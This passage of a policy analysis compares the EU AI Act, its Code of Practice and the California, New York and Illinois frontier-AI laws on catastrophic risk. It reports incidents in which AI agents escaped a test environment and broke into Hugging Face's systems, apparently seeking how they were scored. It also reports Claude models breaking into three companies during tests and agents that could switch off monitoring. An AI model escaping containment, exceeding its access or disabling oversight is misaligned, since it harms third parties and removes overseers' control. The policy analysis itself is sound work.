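Precaution against one disaster can also make another more likely, and Wiener warns of such "catastrophic risk-risk trade-offs". A rule that delays a model with advanced biological skills might slow work on a vaccine during a natural pandemic. A rule that delays a model good at finding software flaws keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Maximin is of little help when both choices could lead to disaster, so governments have to estimate the probabilities. A government may therefore be more precautionary than its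 neighbour without making better decisions.

### A scorecard for catastrophic AI harm

The table below sets out eight questions about any policy on catastrophic AI harm, with an answer towards each end of the scale.

| Question | Less precautionary answer | More precautionary answer |
|---|---|---|
| When does the government act? | After clear evidence of harm, or after release | Before such evidence, and before release or internal use |
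| Which models and developers does the policy cover? | A few released models | All highly capable models, including those in use only inside a company |
| Which harms count? | Deaths and damage that have occurred | Plausible future catastrophes, including loss of control |
| What must developers do? | Disclose their practices | Withhold a model that is too dangerous |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The government must show danger | The developer must show safety |
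| Who verifies? | The developer | An independent body with full access |
| What powers does the government have, and has it used them? | It can ask for information | It can stop a release, and has done so |
| Who is exempt? | Many developers and uses | Few or none |

Timing includes both when a rule is made relative to the evidence and when in a model's life the duty starts. A rule about AI agents breaking out of test environments would have been precautionary in 2025, while the same rule today would partly be a response to the Hugging Face incident. The duty might start before training, before employees use the model, before public release or only after an accident. Accident reporting starts latest, but it can still be precautionary if developers must also report near misses, which may come before a catastrophe. The World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for reporting incidents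 and near misses in only about a quarter of the 24 countries it covered.

A law's coverage depends first on its definitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) checks official definitions of general-purpose AI for six features, such as large scale and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. The EU's definitions include all six. South Korea's and Japan's include four each, but South Korea has a definition in binding law, while Japan's appear only in non-binding instruments. A law with a broad definition can still miss the dangerous models. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that industry lobbying can lead governments to set compute thresholds just above the level of models already on the market, so that a law covers almost no models when it takes effect.

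Models used only inside a company are easy to overlook. Thieves could steal such a model, employees could misuse it, or it could cause damage by itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a law that regulated only public release would not have covered that.

A harm threshold in deaths or dollars is easy to apply after a disaster, but beforehand someone has to judge whether a model could plausibly cause that much damage. The law may also leave unclear whether loss of control counts when nobody has died yet. The World Internet Conference's category of catastrophic risk includes loss of control, deception and self-replication, none of which requires any deaths. A definition that adds many lesser harms can be too wide, because a regulator with a small staff may spend most of its time on those.

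Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help novices make a pathogen. A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish its policy on such risks, even if that policy is weak. A duty to assess requires it to test whether the model gives novices real help. A duty to mitigate also requires it to add safeguards if the test shows that it does. Only a duty to withhold stops the release if the safeguards fail. Governments often combine these duties.

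The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. If the release goes ahead anyway, the government bears the burden, whatever the law calls its procedure, and if the release waits, the developer bears it. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting the developer decide but requiring it to give written reasons that the regulator can challenge.

Verification matters because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays is more independent than the developer's own staff, but less independent than a government laboratory. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* adds two useful questions: whether reviewers have enough access to do the work, and whether a bad finding leads to any correction. The second question matters because an audit provides information but little protection if nothing is corrected.

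Enforcement powers range from requesting documents to imposing fines and ordering a model off the market. For catastrophic harm, the power to stop a release matters more than a large maximum penalty. Exemptions can make these powers ineffective. Lawmakers may exempt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or research projects, small companies and military uses. The World Internet Conference leaves military AI out of its assessment, although it acknowledges the risks. Delaying a law's start date has the same effect as temporarily exempting everyone.

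Adding the eight answers into one score would be a mistake because a weak answer to one question can cancel strong answers to the others. A strict duty that applies to no existing model protects nobody, so its strictness should not make up for the missing coverage. Likewise, the strictness of a duty to withhold dangerous models should not make up for letting the developer alone judge the danger.

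### Law on paper and law in practice

A government can give strict answers to most of these questions in its statutes and still do very little. Britain, by contrast, has no general AI statute, but its AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference. A comparison of legal texts would miss almost all of that work.

What governments do in practice is harder to observe than what their laws say. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* reports that enforcement budgets were hard to find because the legislation did not state them, and that the sources cross-checked to find them sometimes conflicted. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* scores only the provisions in official documents and does not estimate whether enforcement works.

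How many technical staff a regulator has indicates whether it could understand a safety framework. The number of models officials have tested, and whether they tested them before release, is better evidence of caution. The strongest evidence is a release that a government delayed, changed or stopped. But companies seldom announce these interventions, and they also delay models for commercial reasons.

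If a regulator has never stopped a release, its threats may have made developers careful, or it may be inactive. Information requests, warnings and changes to company safety frameworks help distinguish the two, because an inactive regulator produces few of them.

Governments are also harder to compare when one publishes less than another. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* offers a rule worth copying. Evaluators give the lowest score only when a proper search indicates that a provision does not exist. If the search is inconclusive, they mark the item as impossible to score and report how much of the assessment is missing. The rule matters particularly for China, where information about enforcement is public in some sectors and scarce in others. Treating missing information as inaction could make China look less cautious than it is, but crediting it with strict enforcement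 without evidence would be just as unjustified.

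## What does the European Union require of frontier developers?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered only uses of AI, and lawmakers added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 or later, but those are separate from the chapter on models.

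The chapter has bound developers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition includes harm that is reasonably foreseeable but has not yet happened, so in this respect the law is precautionary.

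### Which models the rules cover

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer above this threshold can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so the rules can cover small models that turn out to be dangerous.

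In May 2026, about 18 of the models that the research group Epoch AI tracked exceeded the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Three of them also exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold that American state laws use. These estimates appear in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

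Some of the people who wrote the EU's detailed safety rules think the threshold is too low. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules, and warned that a fixed threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Covering more models may not be more precautionary, because a regulator with few staff would have less time for each one, and models some way behind the frontier are probably not the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

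Developers of systemic-risk models have four further duties:

- evaluate the model;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- keep the model and its infrastructure secure against theft and attack.

CSIS notes that the Act states these duties broadly and gives no details about how to comply. For example, it does not specify a bioweapons test or a result that should stop a release. Those details are in a voluntary Code of Practice.

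### How the Code of Practice works

Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, applies only to models with systemic risk.

The chapter endorses the precautionary principle by name, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The recital concludes from it only that companies should consider trends in capabilities and adoption when they look for risks. This is closer to the weakest version of the principle than to the version that shifts the burden of proof.

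METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template based on the Code, lists four risks that signatories must always examine: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose.

For example, a company assessing biological risk first defines measurable tiers of capability. A model at a low tier might only repeat what textbooks contain, while one at a higher tier might give a novice real help in making a pathogen. At least one tier must exceed the current model's capabilities. The company describes in advance the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

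That decision has to include a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can find ways around safeguards. A model that scores just below a dangerous tier might therefore still be unacceptable.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with further development, use or release. It must withhold or restrict the model, or recall it if it is already on sale, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This duty to withhold is the strictest kind of duty.

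However, the company sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and makes the decision itself. It must send the AI Office a report with its reasons, but only by the time the model goes on the market, so the Office may first see those reasons on the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report with its main reasons and take another 15 business days to send the full one. Releases do not need the AI Office's approval and go ahead unless it intervenes.

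Signatories also have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. A near miss can require an earlier update.

### Outside evaluators

The Act lets developers do all their evaluation internally, but the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is comparably safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

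The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can test for bioweapon risks or loss of control. A company that uses either exception must justify it to the AI Office.

When outside evaluators take part, the Code lets them examine the model's written reasoning and internal activations, and test a version with the fewest safeguards. Without this access, they might learn only that a model refuses dangerous requests, and not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

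CSIS reports that companies objected to the evaluation requirement because it went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The compromise lets companies choose their own evaluators and, at least at first, decide whether they need any.

### Reporting incidents

The Code's deadline for an initial report depends on the type of harm. The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

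| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The order makes sense for catastrophic risk, since a failing power grid or a spreading cyberattack can get much worse within a week.

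The Code adds the five-day category to what the Act requires. The Act's own definition of a serious incident includes deaths, damage to infrastructure and harm to property, but not cyberattacks as such. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that caused no serious damage.

### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Bertuzzi notes that Meta did not. Meta still has to obey the Act. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

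Showing compliance without signing could be harder, because a signatory can point to a text that the Commission has already endorsed. It could also be easier, because a non-signatory can argue that it meets the four duties without outside evaluators or a five-day deadline, since neither is in the Act. The Commission would then have to decide whether the developer's methods were adequate.

### What the Act exempts

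The Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (AGORA's online copy of the *EU AI Act*). Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a developer that sells one model to both armies and the public still has duties for the public version.

The military version of an AI system can be more dangerous than the civilian one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) argues that the AI Act left AI in armed conflict to humanitarian law and national rules, which have not caught up, and that a platform such as Palantir's can serve both civilian and military uses without meaningful EU oversight.

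The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers presumably wanted to spare laboratories the paperwork required for commercial products. But developers of frontier models first run their most dangerous tests before release.

Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. A developer's duties normally begin when it supplies a model for distribution or use on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes that do not affect anyone's rights does not cover models with systemic risk. So a company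 that used an unreleased frontier model to run its European offices would probably have to comply.

However, the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use or own use in the EU. Most frontier developers are American, and one that used an unreleased model only in California might have no duties toward the AI Office until release. The Code partly fills this gap because signatories agree to run lighter tests during development, for instance after a set amount of training. They have to complete a full assessment only before the model goes on the market.

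### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also order a model off the market.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request. It lacked this power earlier in the year, when it spent months, until June, seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

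The EU has few staff to use these powers. When the powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had backed a 2025 call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They admired the existing staff but said that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than usual for government and recruits them directly from AI companies.

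The Commission is trying to make up for the shortage with a panel of scientists and a pool of specialist AI safety firms. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their four additional duties. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

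### The intrusion into Hugging Face

By then the AI Office already had a serious incident to deal with. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and said it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

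OpenAI had been testing the models in what it believed was a closed environment. The models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then got into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

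METR, the independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Nobody died, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but the incident was still a real, if limited, loss of control.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

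Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. However, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were in a better position to know, but they gave no dates, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline.

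In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. Looking beyond past incidents, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

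By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

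Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has a case. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because it happened during internal testing of an unreleased model. The Act exempts such testing, and its incident-reporting duty applies to models on the market. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

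The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI had duties to secure GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and report serious incidents because Sol was already on sale in Europe. This argument seems strong for Sol, but it does not apply to the unreleased model, and OpenAI could reply that the exemption covers a test whichever model it uses.

A third argument relies on the exception for real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exception applies when a model escapes from a test that its developer meant to contain. The Act's definition favours the companies, because an accidental break-in hardly fits its description of real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data.

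The Commission may have a stronger argument under the duty to assess and reduce risk. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company was already selling models with strong hacking skills, the Commission could ask whether it had properly assessed the risks of those skills, wherever the accident occurred. No court has ruled on any of these arguments.

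### Strict law or paper law?

Judged by scope, there is a good case that the EU has the strictest regime. CSIS concluded in 2026 that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. The Commission can also order a model off the market before anyone is hurt, and signatories have promised not to release models whose risks they judge unacceptable. Bertuzzi expects that the rules may delay the release of some advanced models in Europe by a few weeks, which would be a drawback of caution.

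Some evidence also suggests that companies take the law seriously. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It did so before the Commission could fine anyone, and even though it could plausibly have argued that the Act did not apply.

One reason to think the regime is mostly paperwork is that regulators may have to rely on what developers tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, backed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on how much compute a company used or how its model performed in tests. If a regulator has to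 take a company's word for its test results, it can punish missing documents more easily than bad judgment.

Politics may also weaken enforcement. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat action under the Act as an attack on American business. Other critics disagree about how the AI Office should use its limited staff. The German MEP Axel Voss does not want it to spend its energy on "niche concerns", and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned it against focusing only on cyberattacks and loss of control. Spreading its attention more evenly would leave the Office less time for catastrophic risks.

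Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. It had not announced a fine, an order to change a model or a blocked release. Four months is a short time to build a case against companies of this size, and the preparations for formal investigations suggest that the AI Office is active. But the EU's most demanding safety rules are still voluntary, and in most cases the developer still decides whether its own model is safe enough.

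The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore matter even if they ended without a large fine. If the Commission establishes that developers must control risks during testing, the EU will have a binding rule for the stage at which agents have escaped. Otherwise, the Act will leave testing largely to the companies unless lawmakers amend it.

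## Do American states demand more than the European Union?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on frontier models that went much further than the AI Act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted milder laws, which are stricter than the EU's rules on a few points and much weaker on others.

### The bill California nearly adopted

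Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on specialised data) with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Developers would have had to remain able to shut these models down completely, including copies and lightly modified versions under their control. CSIS describes this "kill switch" as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would also have banned developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee their work.

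Many developers rent the chips they train on, and SB 1047 would have required the companies that rent them out to check who their customers were, much as banks do. A regulator could then have learned about a large training run from someone other than the developer. Critics of the EU regime want the AI Office to have an independent check of this kind.

Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

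CSIS concluded in 2026 that a bill like California's SB 1047 "would likely never have been introduced in Europe". Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. EU member states were reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers, and nobody negotiating the AI Act seriously considered compulsory shutdown powers or duties on computing providers.

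The introduction of a bill is weak evidence by itself. Any of California's 120 legislators can introduce one, while in the EU only the Commission can normally propose a law, so California will always produce more outliers. The passage of SB 1047 by both chambers in Sacramento is stronger evidence. But the EU's Code of Practice, published a little over nine months after the bill was vetoed, commits its signatories to withhold models whose risks they judge unacceptable and, with exceptions, to use outside evaluators. Those commitments are voluntary but resemble two of SB 1047's main duties. CSIS's judgement is therefore most convincing about the bill's kill switch and its rules for computing providers.

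Newsom accepted the need for precaution when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. The Assembly's analysis calls this the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while the danger may be growing. He also warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. Although this is an argument for wider coverage, he has not signed a law that provides it.

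### Three laws that passed

The veto led Newsom to commission a report on frontier AI policy, which was published in June 2025. It favoured transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which was written by the same state senator as SB 1047.

Legislators had weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and deleted the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly.

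New York's law had a similar history. The New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The first version of the bill included outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, but the final law has neither. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

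In December 2026, only California's law is in force. It has applied since 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) reported when Newsom signed it, although CSIS gives 2027. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois delays the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028.

All three are concerned with catastrophic risk, which they define in nearly the same words. The risk must be a foreseeable one that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: 

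- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under these laws, catastrophic risk does not include risk from a model repeating information already available elsewhere or from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as property damage. The EU's definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar value of damage, and its Code of Practice also covers large-scale manipulation and breaches of fundamental rights.

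### How many developers do the laws cover?

Each law has two tiers. A frontier developer is any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The smaller companies must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but only the large ones must have a safety framework. CSIS treats the revenue test as a condition for being covered at all, which understates the laws' reach.

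According to CSIS, the three models Epoch AI had found above the American threshold by May 2026 were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By that count, the state laws covered two developers.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they used and Epoch AI can list only the models it can estimate. The laws also count all the computing that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that starts with a model trained on 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and uses another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning crosses the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

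Lawyers expect more than two developers to be covered. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies the Illinois law is likely to affect. Plaintiffs in a private lawsuit filed in November 2026 call those three, Meta and SpaceX "Frontier AI Companies", but the label has no legal force. The number should be clearer in 2027, when New York and Illinois must start publishing lists of the large developers that have filed statements with them.

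The EU's lower threshold also covers companies some way behind the leaders. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, which no state official can do, and this power matters more for catastrophic risk. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap distilled model, meaning one trained on the outputs of a stronger model, in January 2025, earlier versions of New York's bill tried to cover such models, but the legislature dropped the idea. A small model that gave novices real help in making a pathogen would therefore fall outside all three state laws, unless further training took it above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

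### The state laws and the EU rules compared

The EU column in this table combines the AI Act, which binds everyone, with the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (FLOP) | 10<sup>25</sup>, or designation | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
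| Safety framework | Code signatories | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Independent check | Evaluation of the model (Code, with exceptions) | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for first incident report | 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under a general EU directive | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
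| Power to order a model off the market | Yes | No | No | No |
| In force | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The fines differ most. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million state penalty is 0.005 percent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. Publicity may matter more to such a company than the fine, and a state can take more than one violation to court. But a developer under pressure to release a model before its rivals could easily treat $1 million as a cost of doing business.

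From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's ownership, location and contact details, not safety. A company that fails to file one can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Once large developers file, the state charges them for the cost of administering the law, which could spare the two regulators some of the staff shortages that the EU's AI Office has had.

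#### Models in use inside a company

The states are stricter than the EU about unreleased models. The AI Act's duties normally begin when a model goes on the European market, and the Act exempts most testing before then. The state laws apply to a company that has started training a frontier model, and their definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing, storing or using such a model.

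The framework must explain how the company manages the dangers of using its models internally, including the danger that a model will get around its overseers. A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these dangers about every three months, unless it agrees another schedule. The state may therefore learn about a model weeks after staff start using it, but the AI Act does not require an American company to tell the AI Office about a model that it uses only in California.

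#### Reporting incidents

New York and Illinois have the shortest general deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. CSIS lists Illinois with California at 15 days, but the Illinois statute sets 72 hours. In all three states, developers must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

However, the state laws require reports on far fewer kinds of incident, listing only four. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights and the second is loss of control, but both count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is actual catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

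| Incident | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model shuts down a power grid for good, with no injuries and $500 million in damage | 2 days | No report | No report |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| A model escapes control and kills one person | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| An incident threatens imminent death | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

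The table assumes that the model did not also deceive its developer. The second row is the most worrying for catastrophic risk. A report that weights were stolen is most useful before anyone uses them, but a state would hear about the theft only after someone had been hurt.

The attack on Hugging Face is another hard case. Nobody was injured, so three of the four categories do not apply. OpenAI could have owed California a report only if its agents had used deception to get past its controls, which is debatable. That category more closely fits OpenAI's later report, in October 2026, that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone's Associated Press article on the state's lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

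#### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

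The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and disclosures. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help with bioweapons before staff use it widely. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test and acted on the result, but would not have to repeat the test or judge its quality. The company might still pass if its framework set the danger threshold too high for any model to reach.

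An evaluator under the EU's Code examines the model itself, which is a more direct check on danger than the Illinois audit. But a developer can avoid the Code by not signing it, and signatories have two exceptions, whereas a large developer that operates in Illinois cannot opt out of the audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead only if that standard includes equivalent audits. This condition matters because the Trump administration wants federal law to override state rules like these.

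### Do the laws only write down what companies already do?

The obvious objection to all three laws is that they changed little. New York's legislature conceded in the act's findings that the major developers already write and publish frameworks voluntarily. CSIS found that the states' most ambitious proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Drafts in both California and New York included third-party audits, which industry opposition helped remove. The companies also decide what goes into their frameworks. Illinois requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including outside assessment, but a company could simply say that it uses no outside assessors.

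But the companies had not been doing everything they promised. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Another group graded companies on the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, giving Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. According to New York's findings, not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information.

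The state laws also require a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If the framework commits the company to withhold a model that crosses some danger threshold, releasing that model breaks the law. This is the closest the state laws come to a general duty to withhold dangerous models. The company can avoid the restriction by rewriting the framework first, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

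In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Before the law took effect in January 2026, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking its own commitments.

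Some duties are new in substance too. No company is known to have sent state officials quarterly summaries of the risks of its internal models before the law required it. In Illinois, large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, update them monthly on the investigation and pass the reports to directors every quarter. California lets employees sue if their employer retaliates, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's law includes none of these protections for employees, which CSIS called a missed opportunity.

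The objection is mostly right about the frameworks but wrong about the duties around them. It also applies to part of the EU's regime, since the Code of Practice resembles company frameworks too. But the Code sets more of the content itself. For example, it names four risks that every signatory must examine and requires signatories to leave a safety margin.

OpenAI seems to have decided that SB 53 was too weak. It had opposed the law, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company might want a stricter law because it has changed its mind about the danger, or because it expects stricter rules anyway and wants its competitors to face them too.

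### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

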